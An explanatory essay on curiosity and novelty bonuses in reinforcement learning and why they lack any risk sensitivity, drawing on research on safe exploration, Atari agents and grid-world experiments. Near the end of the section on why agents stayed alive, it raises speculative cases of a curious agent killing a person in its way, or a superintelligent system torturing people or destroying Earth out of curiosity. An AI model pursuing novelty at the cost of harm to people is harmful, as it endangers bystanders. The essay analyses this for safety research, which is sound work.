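# Novelty-Seeking Without Risk Sensitivity in Exploring Agents

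## Exploration, curiosity and caution in learning agents

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In many tasks, rewards are so rare that an agent acting at random never finds one, so designers often add a second reward for reaching situations that are new to the agent. This second reward makes the agent seek novelty but does not account for danger. The agent receives as much for reaching a new situation that will wreck it or injure a bystander as for reaching a harmless one. An agent with such a reward and no matching caution has novelty-seeking without risk sensitivity, where risk sensitivity means giving possible bad outcomes more weight in a choice than they would have in an average over all outcomes.

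### States, actions and rewards

At each step the agent is in some state, a description of its situation. A delivery robot's state might be its position, load and remaining charge. The agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state (often partly by chance), and the agent receives a numerical reward. The agent chooses actions using a policy, a rule that gives an action or a set of probabilities over actions for every state. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) uses the field's standard model, the Markov decision process, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the present state and action.

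An agent that maximized only its next reward would never cross an empty corridor to reach a prize. The usual target is therefore the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 100 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 35 to the return if $\gamma$ is 0.9, and about 90 if it is 0.99. The same policy yields different returns on different runs because of chance, and the standard objective is the average over all of them. An agent with that objective is risk-neutral, meaning it values an option by its average outcome alone, so it has no preference between a sure 50 and an even chance of 0 or 100.

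### Why repeating the best known action fails

The simplest policy for a learner is the greedy one, which always takes the action with the highest estimated payoff so far. Kaelbling and colleagues described its flaw in the section *Greedy Strategies* of their 1996 survey of the field. Suppose one lever pays 1 every time, and another pays 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. A greedy agent tries each once, gets 1 from the first and, by bad luck, 0 from the second, and pulls the first lever from then on. The second lever pays five times as much on average, but the agent never learns this because it would have to pull that lever again to correct its estimate.

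Commuters also explore too little. Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015), in *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, studied a February 2014 strike that closed part of the London Underground and forced some regular travellers to take other routes. According to the University of Cambridge, about one in 20 of the affected commuters kept their new route after the strike, and the time they saved in the long run outweighed the time that everyone lost during it. This exploration carried little risk, though, because an unfamiliar Tube route normally does nothing worse than make a commuter late.

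Exploration means taking an action that looks worse, given what the agent already knows, in order to learn something. In the easiest method, the agent usually takes the action it currently rates best but picks one at random on, say, one step in 20. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2019), in *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, explain that this works when rewards follow almost every action but fails when they are sparse. Their example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player moves between rooms and is rewarded only for finding an object or reaching an exit. If the first reward required one exact sequence of 20 moves, with four choices at each, random play would produce it about once in a trillion attempts.

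Random exploration is also a safety problem because it ignores past outcomes and so, as Amin and colleagues note, can repeatedly select the same unsafe action. Directed exploration uses the agent's experience to steer it towards what it has seen least. This fixes the inefficiency of random exploration, but whether it improves safety depends on what guides the agent.

### Extrinsic and intrinsic reward

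Extrinsic reward is the reward an agent gets for the task its designers set. Intrinsic reward is one that it computes for itself from its own experience. Aubret and colleagues compare two students with the same mathematics homework, one of whom finds it interesting while the other is after a good grade. Most curious agents have both motives at once, in a simple sum:

$$r = r_e + \beta r_i$$

Here $r_e$ is the extrinsic reward, $r_i$ is the intrinsic reward, and $\beta$ is the weight on curiosity. The agent works only for the task when $\beta = 0$ and explores with little regard for it when $\beta$ is very large.

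Several quantities can serve as $r_i$. A novelty bonus is high for states the agent has rarely met and falls as they become familiar. Other designs reward the agent's prediction errors, or information gain, which is how much an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how the world works. Empowerment is a rather different quantity that measures how much the agent's actions influence what happens next.

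Adding an intrinsic reward to the task reward changes the problem the agent is solving. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, warn that an intrinsic reward that never fades can leave the trained policy short of the best one for the task, and they allow its weight to shrink over time. They also note that maximizing the sum of the two rewards can be read as maximizing extrinsic return subject to a minimum total intrinsic reward. Read this way, the objective requires some exploration but does not limit harm.

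When an agent maximizes the sum of an extrinsic reward $r_e$ and a novelty bonus, only $r_e$ can account for danger. A designer can attach a penalty of 1,000 to a crash, which may be enough to deter an agent that has crashed before. But an agent that learns only from the rewards it has received must crash at least once before the penalty affects its policy, and the novelty bonus is highest for the states it has not yet tried.

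### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a coin that may be biased. Doubt about the bias is epistemic uncertainty, which can be removed with more experience, and a thousand flips would nearly settle the question. The randomness of each flip is aleatoric uncertainty, which remains however many times the coin is flipped, because even a coin known to be fair lands unpredictably.

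The distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, may not matter to a learner that has to predict immediately. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) argue in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that it starts to matter once the learner can postpone a decision or act to find out more. An exploring agent can always act to find out more, but this reduces only epistemic uncertainty. An agent whose intrinsic reward mixes the two can therefore be rewarded for noise indefinitely. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that the boundary between them depends on what the learner can observe, because a new measurement can make seemingly random outcomes predictable.

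Hazards can also be epistemic, like ice of unknown thickness, or aleatoric, like a machine known to injure one user in a thousand.

### Three parts of caution

Caution in a machine is better treated as several traits than as one, because a designer can include any of them and leave out the others. These traits include expecting hazards, weighting bad outcomes more heavily than an average would, and giving any weight to harm to others.

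An agent can accurately expect a danger and still not avoid it, as an example from *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows. A delivery robot earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps through a crowd, with a 1% chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. A robot that expects no hazard values the direct route at 90 points and the safe one at 80. A robot with accurate expectations values them at 89 and 80, so it also takes the direct route.

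The robot can instead judge each route by the average over its worst 5% of trips, a criterion known as conditional value at risk (CVaR). On the direct route, one in five of those trips ends in the robot's destruction, which lowers the average to 72, so the robot goes around.

These points measure only the robot's own losses. If, on one trip in a hundred, the robot instead knocked down a pedestrian and still delivered its parcel on time, the direct route would be worth 90 points on every trip. Even a robot that predicted the injuries perfectly and was extremely averse to bad outcomes would still take that route, because it would lose no points for injuring a pedestrian. *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) groups harm to humans with damage to expensive equipment as dangers of exploration. They are separate engineering problems, because a robot loses future reward if it is destroyed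 but not if it injures a stranger.

The first two parts, pessimistic expectations and extra weight on bad outcomes, are harder to tell apart from behaviour. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, included both in a model of mice investigating a new object, along with a drive to explore. They could not tell from the animals' behaviour which of the two was holding a timid mouse back. In the model, pessimistic expectations concern only epistemic uncertainty, so enough harmless experience gradually removes them. Extra weight on bad outcomes also applies to aleatoric uncertainty, so it remains even when the odds are fully known.

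### Mistakes that cannot be undone

Most theory about exploration assumes that the environment is ergodic, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, put it informally: "any mistake can be forgiven eventually." Caution hardly matters in such an environment because the agent can later make up whatever it loses, so an algorithm can simply favour the states it has visited least.

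Moldovan and Abbeel complain that researchers present this assumption as a harmless technicality when it rarely holds in practice. Most physical systems would break before the agent had explored very much. A robot helicopter cannot recover on its own from a crash, and a skier who goes down into a valley without a lift cannot get back up. Such states are traps because the agent cannot return from them to where it was. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) includes a literal trap, a crater that a simulated rover can enter but never leave.

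The assumption that mistakes are reversible can also be easy to miss. An agent that practises on a video game gets a fresh start whenever it dies, so every mistake is reversible by construction. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) identifies a subtler form of the assumption, in which an agent is scored only against the best it could do from its current state. By that standard, an agent in a permanent disaster is performing optimally, since nothing it does there makes any difference.

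Plaut and colleagues describe a "Heaven or Hell" problem in which an agent chooses between two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. With no prior knowledge and nobody to ask, the agent cannot tell them apart, so no algorithm can guarantee a good result. Any method that guarantees safe exploration therefore needs information from a source other than the agent's own trials.

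Ergodicity has a second meaning, which concerns averages. Baumann and colleagues call a reward process ergodic when the average over many agents at one moment equals the average over one agent's long life. The delivery robot's rewards are not ergodic in this sense. A large fleet averages 89 points per robot on its first trip, but a single robot that always takes the direct route has a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. The problem comes from averaging trip by trip, not from risk-neutrality. When expected points are added up over a whole career, without discounting, the safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip onwards.

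Their other example is harder to fix. A player bets everything on each of a series of fair coin flips, gaining 50% on heads and losing 40% on tails. The average holding grows by 5% a round, so a risk-neutral agent bets all it has every time. After 100 rounds, a starting sum of 100 grows to about 13,000 on average, but a player who gets 50 heads and 50 tails has only about half a point left. A few players who win enormous sums raise the average. Baumann and colleagues report that a standard learning algorithm trained on this game also ended with less than it started with.

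### Origins

Both lines of research are older than present-day AI systems. In *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, Schmidhuber (1991) rewarded an agent whenever its predictions of the world were wrong. As the predictions improved, the reward shrank and the agent moved on, which is what the title calls boredom. In a second 1991 paper, *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, he noted that such an agent would fixate on anything inherently unpredictable, so he rewarded improvement in the predictions instead. He added this signal to the external reward, which is the sum given above with $\beta = 1$. In a partly random test world of 100 states, prediction error fell up to ten times faster than under random search.

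Safe exploration was already a research topic when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues, listed it among the field's main problems. A later review, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024), defines it as minimizing the harm that arises from an algorithm's learning process. Amodei and colleagues observed that common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid danger, and that an agent following a coherent exploratory plan could do more damage than one acting at random. They thought that a little prior knowledge should often be enough to prevent this. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

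People usually already have that knowledge. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice with a model helicopter who lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down and tries again, always staying low enough to land safely if the power were cut. These movements show both curiosity about the controls and care for the helicopter. An engineer can give a machine the curiosity without the care by adding one term to the sum it maximizes. If curiosity is only part of what people value, what does a machine get when its designers build in only that part?

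## How a novelty reward works, and why it leads agents towards danger

Researchers have computed novelty rewards from visit counts, from the agent's prediction errors, from how badly one neural network imitates another, and from changes in the agent's beliefs. None of these rewards includes a term for harm.

### Visit counts

The simplest novelty bonus needs only a tally. On its $n$-th visit to a state $s$, the agent receives

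$$r_i = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n(s)}}$$

The bonus is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. The square root comes from statistics, where the margin of error around an average shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the bonus is large wherever the agent's estimates could still be far off. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2016) takes this form from a 2008 algorithm by Strehl and Littman, which has a guaranteed limit on how far the agent can fall short of the best policy. R-MAX, an older algorithm that Moldovan and Abbeel use as an example, has a cruder bonus. It adds the largest reward available anywhere in the environment to every transition the agent does not yet know well, so an untested cliff edge is at first as attractive to the agent as the best outcome in the environment.

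Counting breaks down when the state is a camera image or a game screen, because hardly any image occurs twice and almost every count is zero. Bellemare and colleagues replaced the tally with a pseudo-count, which they derived from a model that assigns a probability to each screen. If the model gives a screen probability $\rho$ now and would give it $\rho'$ after seeing it once more, the pseudo-count is

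$$\hat{N} = \frac{\rho\,(1-\rho')}{\rho'-\rho}$$

If one more sighting would raise the screen's probability only from 10% to 10.9%, the pseudo-count $\hat{N}$ is about 10. A rise from 1% to 10% gives an $\hat{N}$ of 0.1, so the screen counts as nearly new. In *Freeway*, a game where a chicken crosses a busy road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing and then grew roughly in proportion to the actual number of crossings.

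They then used a bonus of $0.05/\sqrt{\hat{N}+0.01}$ on five Atari games in which random exploration does badly. A new screen earned a bonus of 0.5, and a pseudo-count of 1 cut that to about 0.05. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but within 50 million frames the agent with the bonus was reliably getting through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level. Those rooms are full of deadly traps, but the bonus depends only on $\hat{N}$.

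### Prediction error

An agent can also measure novelty by trying to predict what will happen next and checking how wrong it was. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, built such an agent from neural networks. One network condenses each screen into a short list of numbers, its features, written $\phi(s)$. Another takes the present features and the agent's action and predicts the features of the next screen, $\hat{\phi}(s_{t+1})$. The bonus is the squared distance between prediction and outcome:

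$$r_i = \frac{\eta}{2}\,\big\lVert \hat{\phi}(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1}) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the scale. As in Schmidhuber's first design, the bonus fades as the predictions improve. In a first-person maze whose goal lay 270 steps from the start, an agent without the bonus never learned to reach the goal, and an agent with it always did.

The features determine what can surprise the agent. Pathak and colleagues trained the feature network to predict, from two successive screens, which action the agent had taken between them. This makes the network keep whatever the agent's actions change and drop things like leaves moving in a breeze. They argue that good features should also represent things the agent can't control but that can affect it, such as a vehicle driven by someone else. The features can therefore contain information about a hazard, but the formula uses that information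 only to measure surprise, which it adds to the reward. If the agent predicts an oncoming car's path badly, it gets a larger bonus.

### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, found that the agent need not predict anything meaningful. They set up a network $f$ with random weights and never changed it. They then trained a second network $\hat{f}$ to imitate the output of $f$ on everything the agent saw, and paid the agent the imitation error:

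$$r_i = \big\lVert \hat{f}(x) - f(x) \big\rVert^2$$

This works because a neural network makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data, so a large error on screen $x$ means that the agent has seen little like $x$ before. To check this, Burda and colleagues trained the imitating network on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The more examples of the other digit they included, the smaller the error on new images of it. Random events keep the error high when an agent predicts its next observation, but not here, because $f$ always gives the same answer for the same input.

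The output of $f$ has no meaning, so this bonus is an especially clear example of how a novelty reward measures unfamiliarity. If the outputs of $f$ and $\hat{f}$ differ for a screen showing an injured person, that is only because few earlier screens looked like it.

### Information gain

Information gain rewards the agent for changing its mind. The agent holds a probability distribution over possible models of its environment, $p(\theta)$, and updates it after every observation. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, add the size of the update to the task reward:

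$$r = r_e + \eta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\theta \mid \text{history}, a, s')\;\big\|\;p(\theta \mid \text{history})\,\big]$$

Here $a$ is the agent's action, $s'$ is the state that follows, and $\eta$ corresponds to $\beta$ in the general formula. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new beliefs differ from the old ones, and it is zero if the observation changed nothing. For large networks the updated beliefs are too hard to compute exactly, so VIME approximates them. In simulated control tasks with rare rewards, such as driving an underpowered car out of a valley, VIME did much better than agents that only added random noise to their actions, which almost never reached the goal.

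Suppose an agent thinks a ledge has a 90% chance of being solid and a 10% chance of being loose, and then steps on it. If the ledge holds, the agent's beliefs change only a little, and it receives a bonus of $\log_2(1/0.9) \approx 0.15$ bits. If the ledge gives way, the bonus is $\log_2(1/0.1) \approx 3.3$ bits, over twenty times as much, because the agent expected a collapse less. The same holds for any accident that an agent rightly thinks unlikely.

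These bonuses are related, though their formulas differ. Bellemare and colleagues proved, under some conditions on the model, that information gain never exceeds $1/\hat{N}$, so it must fade as the pseudo-count grows. None of these bonuses guarantees that the agent learns as much as it could. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes a machine on which an agent must choose permanently between finding out whether an alarm will ever ring and playing with a colourful display whose workings it already knows. An agent that maximizes a count bonus over a long enough run chooses the display, and so does an agent that maximizes the surprise of its observations.

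### Turning the bonus into a penalty

A designer can use the same measure of unfamiliarity to reward novelty or to penalize it. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used the imitation error as a penalty. They had a language model write many answers to each question, and a second model, the reward model, scored the answers and picked the best. As the number of candidates grew, the reward model increasingly picked odd answers that scored well because of flaws in its scoring. On a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 candidates. Yu and colleagues then trained a network to imitate the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and subtracted the network's error on each new answer from that answer's score. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 candidates.

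Yu and colleagues describe caution as the reverse of curiosity, which is fair for their problem because the scorer could not judge unfamiliar answers. But a penalty for novelty contains no more information about harm than a bonus for novelty does. It discourages harmless novelty and does nothing to discourage dangers that are familiar from the training data.

Novelty bonuses are now also used to train language models. *CDE* (2025) rewards a model for producing sentences that it assigned a low probability. An unlimited bonus can make training unstable, so the method caps it at a fraction of the task reward, which discourages the model from giving up quality for novelty.

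### The ledge

A small calculation shows how a novelty bonus trades against danger. An agent with no task reward stands in a room it knows well, where staying pays a bonus of 0.1. Beside the room is a ledge it has never visited, which pays 1. One time in ten, an agent that steps on the ledge falls and never gets back. Let $V$ be the total novelty the agent expects to collect later if it does not fall, and suppose that $V$ is the same for both choices. The two options are then worth

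$$\text{ledge: } 1 + 0.9V \qquad\qquad \text{room: } 0.1 + V$$

The ledge is worth more whenever $V$ is below 9. Survival counts here only as a source of future bonuses. For any risk $p$, the agent takes the ledge whenever $V$ is below $0.9/p$, so it accepts a 1% chance of permanent loss for any $V$ under 90.

The size of $V$ depends partly on the discount factor. If later steps pay an average bonus of 0.1, $V$ is 4.9 for a discount factor of 0.98 and 9.9 for a factor of 0.99. The agent with the lower factor steps onto the ledge, while the one with the higher factor stays in the room. Designers usually choose the discount factor based on how well training goes. Burda and colleagues, for instance, compared 0.99 with 0.999 for the novelty reward by scores and rooms found.

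$V$ also shrinks as the agent learns. Early on it might be 20, which makes the room worth 20.1 and the ledge 19, so the agent stays away from the ledge. Once the agent has explored most of its surroundings, $V$ might be 5, which makes the room worth 5.1 and the ledge 5.5. A purely curious agent therefore tends to visit dangerous places last, when little else is new. This makes testing harder, because an agent that has avoided the ledge for a thousand steps may have done so only because there was more novelty elsewhere.

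All of this assumes that the agent knows the odds of falling. An agent that learns only from its own experience values the ledge at $1 + V$ until it has fallen from something similar.

Now suppose that a fall returns the agent to its starting point with the same novelty still ahead of it. The ledge is then worth $1 + 0.9V + 0.1V$, or $1 + V$. This is more than the room is worth for every value of $V$, so the agent always takes the ledge.

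As with the delivery robot and the pedestrian, the sum does not include harm to others. If the agent never falls but has a 10% chance of knocking a stone onto somebody below, the ledge is again worth $1 + V$. If the agent has never seen such an accident, seeing one adds a further bonus.

### Removing the end of the game

Two 2018 papers on curious agents describe training set up so that an agent would lose less return by dying. Training on video games is normally divided into episodes, each running from the start of a game to "game over". The software signals the end of the episode, and the agent's return includes no reward after that point, so game over affects the agent's calculations in the same way as the permanent fall.

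In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) studied what agents do without any task reward. They noticed that the end-of-episode signal contained information about the task. In *Breakout*, the player uses a paddle to keep a ball in the air and knock out bricks. An agent whose only reward is 1 point for every step it stays alive will score well, because staying alive requires hitting the ball. An agent that receives negative rewards will instead try to end the game as fast as it can. The researchers therefore removed the signal, so that death was just another transition between states, "to be avoided only if it is boring".

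This was a sound way to test what curiosity can do alone, because an agent that stays alive with the help of a signal from the software when it dies is not relying on curiosity alone.

The paper on random network distillation gives a different reason. It describes a player, Alice, who is trying a tricky manoeuvre to reach what she thinks is a secret room. She will probably fail and lose the game, but her curiosity will be well rewarded if she succeeds. Setting her future return to zero when the game ends "might make her overly risk averse". Burda and colleagues argue that the real drawback of losing is that Alice must replay the opening, which no longer interests her much. They conclude that the novelty reward should continue after a game ends, because the agent can still find new states in the next one.

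They did not let the game's own score carry on past game over, because an agent could then pick up a reward near the start, get itself killed and repeat this forever. They instead trained the agent to make two estimates, one of future points, which stops at game over, and one of future novelty, which does not. This agent could lose points by dying, but dying never reduced its expected novelty to zero.

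### What the curious agents achieved

The large-scale study covered 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two simulated robotics tasks, a two-player version of *Pong* and two mazes. The agents trained on prediction error alone, and the researchers used the game scores only to evaluate them. Two versions of the agent, which used different features, beat random play in 75% and 70% of the Atari games. The Mario agent, trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game, discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated ant with eight joints began to walk. When curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, the rallies grew so long that they broke the emulator.

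In some games, including *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, a curious agent could do worse than random play. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity does well in so many games because designers set them up to lead players from one new thing to the next. If so, the results are better evidence about games than about the world outside them. Burda and colleagues also added a small curiosity bonus to the ordinary score in five Atari games with rare rewards, and this raised the agent's game score in four.

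In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents running on the distillation bonus alone consistently found more than half of the 24 rooms on the first level, and one run found 21. They found more rooms when their novelty return continued past game over than when it stopped there. Letting it continue meant that dying lost the agent less reward, but a researcher who looked only at rooms found would have had good reason to choose it. With the game's score added to the reward, the best agent often found 22 rooms, and one run visited all 24. The mean score was 8,152, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a bonus and 4,753 for an average human player.

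### Why the agents mostly stayed alive

The agents in the large-scale study learned to avoid dying, although nothing punished them for it. Burda and colleagues explain that death returned the agent to the beginning of the game, which it had seen many times and could predict well. In *Breakout*, the remaining bricks form increasingly complicated patterns as a game goes on, while losing the last life brings back the same full wall. The agent learned to keep the ball in play because the new patterns earned it more novelty reward than the familiar wall.

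Pathak and colleagues had seen the same thing a year earlier. Their Mario agent received no reward for dodging enemies, killing them or avoiding fatal events, yet it learned to do all three and got through more than 30% of the first level. They suggest that an agent killed early sees only a small part of the game and soon runs out of new things to see. Their agent got stuck 38% of the way through the level, at a pit it could cross only with an exact sequence of 15 to 20 key presses. It kept falling in, and since it had never seen what lay beyond, it had no reason to practise the jump.

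After a restart, the agent misses novelty $c$ while it works its way back. The ledge is then worth $1 + V - 0.1c$, and the agent stays in the room only if $c$ is more than 9. An agent far into a game has a long and boring way back, which may be enough to deter it. Near the start, $c$ is close to zero, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid the ledge. This kind of caution depends on how tedious the early part of the environment is and does not reflect how bad the accident is.

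This protection disappears when there is no restart. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) notes that a curious game-player learns to avoid death only because restarting is boring to it, and concludes that curiosity greatly benefits the learner but cannot ensure safety. A robot that falls off a cliff stays at the bottom instead of returning to a familiar room. Baumann and colleagues call such a trap an absorbing state.

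An agent that knew this would at least count the loss of all its future novelty, as in the ledge example with a permanent fall. An agent that had practised in a simulator with restarts might not. Suppose that each fall in the simulator lost the agent 2 units of novelty, and that $V$ is now 50. It then values the ledge at $1 + 50 - 0.2 = 50.8$ and the room at 50.1, so it steps out. But if a fall is permanent, the ledge is worth only 46, so stepping out is a mistake even if novelty is all that matters. The agent underestimates the loss because it learned about falls in a simulator where it could restart.

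Restarts earn the agent little novelty reward, which gives it a reason to avoid dying but no reason to protect anyone else. Pathak and colleagues point out that curiosity rewarded the Mario agent for killing enemies, because this opened the way to new parts of the game. That does not matter in a game, where, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* observes, there is a limit to how bad the consequences can get. But the same formula would also reward an agent for killing a person who blocked its way to something new. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* imagines an extreme case, in which a superintelligent system tortures people to understand them better, or destroys the Earth because nobody has done so before. This is speculation, but none of the four bonuses contains a term that would penalize such acts.

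### Dancing with skulls

The novelty bonus described so far does not directly depend on how dangerous a situation is. In practice, dangerous situations can still earn a larger bonus, because they tend to be rare in an agent's experience.

Burda and colleagues plotted the distillation bonus over one episode of *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent passed through 17 rooms and picked up a torch for the first time. They matched many of the spikes in the bonus to events on the screen. Four spikes coincided with losing a life, eight with narrowly escaping an enemy, three with passing a difficult obstacle, and two with picking up an object. The proportions mean little, because this is a single episode from a game in which almost everything of interest can kill the agent. The episode does show that the agent received a larger bonus when it died or nearly died.

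The same paper reports, under the heading "dancing with skulls", that once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept interacting with dangerous objects. It jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved in between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The researchers saw similar behaviour in another game, *Pitfall!*. They suggest that dangerous states are hard to reach, so the agent has less past experience of them than of safer ones.

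If that explanation is right, it should apply well beyond this game. An agent can stay in a safe corridor indefinitely, so the corridor soon becomes familiar. It can spend only a moment above a moving skull before it must land or die, so such moments stay rare and keep earning a novelty bonus. Any hazard that cuts visits short will stay novel for longer than a safe place does. The explanation also fits the timing of the behaviour, which appeared when the agent had no more points within reach. Dying then did not reduce its score, and had never reduced its novelty reward by much.

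The evidence is thin, however. Burda and colleagues describe what they saw when they watched the agent play, but they do not report how often the behaviour occurred or compare the agent with one that had no bonus. They say only that the behaviour "might be related" to the rarity of dangerous states.

### Counting deaths on lava and ice

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, built a small grid world with walls, lava and ice to measure both exploration and death. Stepping into lava kills the agent and ends the episode, and moves on ice have random results. The agent starts in a corner, and the way out leads through a gap between walls and lava. Further on, it can reach a larger area either by a shortcut across the ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

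They compared agents with different intrinsic rewards and no task reward, running each for 10,000 steps and repeating this five times. One agent received a count-based novelty bonus and another received information gain. A third received empowerment, which has this formula:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{\omega(a \mid s)} I(S'; A \mid s)$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $\omega$ gives the probability of choosing each action in state $s$. The mutual information $I$ is the number of bits of information that the next state gives about the action. The formula takes the maximum over all $\omega$ because empowerment measures the influence the agent could have, whatever it actually does. An agent in this grid can move forward, turn left or turn right. If each action reliably leads to a different state, its empowerment is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits. If the ground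 moves it at random regardless of its action, its empowerment is zero.

Empowerment includes a kind of self-preservation that the novelty bonuses lack. In *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, since a dead agent influences nothing. They say that maximizing empowerment therefore gives an agent a natural aversion to dying. They also say that the measure is not meant to make an agent explore. An agent that maximizes empowerment can be satisfied anywhere it has plenty of control, while a curious agent leaves a place once it knows it. They see empowerment and curiosity as complements.

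The results on the grid fit that description. The information-gain agent discovered the most states, but it often risked death because it kept trying to predict exactly where the ice would send it and slid into the lava. The empowerment agent never died, but it never left its starting state. Its model of the grid probably explains this. Until the agent has experience of a cell, the model treats every outcome there as almost equally likely, so an unexplored floor cell appears to offer no more control than a patch of ice.

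An agent whose reward was information gain plus empowerment explored most of the grid and made more discoveries per death than an agent with either reward alone. Its reward was highest in places that it could control but did not yet know well. It kept away from the ice once it recognized that it had no control there, but it had to learn this by experience. It could do so because death only ended an episode.

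Mantiuk and colleagues then repeated the comparison with a more realistic agent. The first agent received its exact position and direction, while the second, built on a system called DreamerV3, saw only part of the grid as an image and had to learn its own representation of the world over a million steps. The empowerment agent now explored all of the corner room where it started but still did not get through the gap beside the lava. Combining the two rewards helped less clearly than before.

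They also trained this agent in four simpler worlds, each either harmful or harmless and either predictable or random, and then tested it on new layouts with only a task reward. Agents trained on novelty or information gain did best in the predictable worlds, and agents trained on empowerment did best in the random ones. Combined rewards generally did at least as well as each single reward. The novelty agent encountered the least variety. Its internal representation kept shifting slightly as it learned, so it could collect a bonus for seeing the same things encoded differently.

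The simpler agent provides the clearer evidence that a second drive can offset the dangers of curiosity. That evidence comes from five runs on one small grid, where the main danger was also a loss of control. A drive for control causes its own problems, and it protects only the agent.

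## Distraction by noise and by the bonus itself

Unpredictable ice drew the information-gain agent into danger, but randomness can also stall a curious agent in a safe environment. In the noisy-television problem, an agent rewarded for its prediction errors finds a television showing random pictures and stays to watch.

### Why the bonus never fades

Suppose the bonus for an outcome is its surprise, $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the agent gave it. An agent that knows a coin is fair gives each side a probability of one half, so it gets a bonus of 1 bit on every toss, even though it has nothing left to learn about the coin. A bonus equal to the squared prediction error has the same flaw. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss.

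With a perfect model, the average surprise equals the entropy of the outcome:

$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits, and a fair die has 2.58. A screen of a thousand random black or white pixels has 1,000 bits per frame, so an agent that maximizes surprise prefers the screen to the die and the die to the coin. Burda and colleagues add that an agent has the same problem in an environment that isn't truly random if its learning algorithm is poor, its model is too simple or it sees only part of its surroundings. For example, a card that someone shuffles out of sight has a definite face, but the agent can predict it no better than a die roll.

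Count bonuses fade, but their total has no limit. A bonus of $1/\sqrt{n}$ adds up to about 199 over 10,000 visits to one state, or about 1,859 if the agent spreads those visits evenly over 100 states. This explains why the agent in the example from Viteri and colleagues prefers the colourful display. The display keeps producing many different labels, while finding out about the alarm produces very few.

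### Televisions in mazes and games

Burda and colleagues had not noticed the problem in their game experiments, so they built a nine-room maze to produce it. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 only when it reached the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal, while agents that also received a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time.

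The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently when the experiment ran long enough.

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, found a similar but unintended trap in the Atari game *Bank Heist*. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. The banks move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. An agent trained only on prediction error kept driving in and out and dropping dynamite, because it could predict neither the banks' new positions nor the explosions. Banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car, so the agent's score rose while it covered less and less of the maze, and the score alone would have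 misled a researcher into thinking that it was exploring well.

### Noise that the agent can switch on

The features that Pathak and colleagues used can leave out whatever the agent's actions do not affect, which makes some noise easy to filter out. Noise that the agent can control, such as the random picture on a television with a remote control, is harder to filter out. To detect whether the agent has changed the channel, the feature network has to encode what was on before and after, so the random picture enters the features and its unpredictability adds to the bonus.

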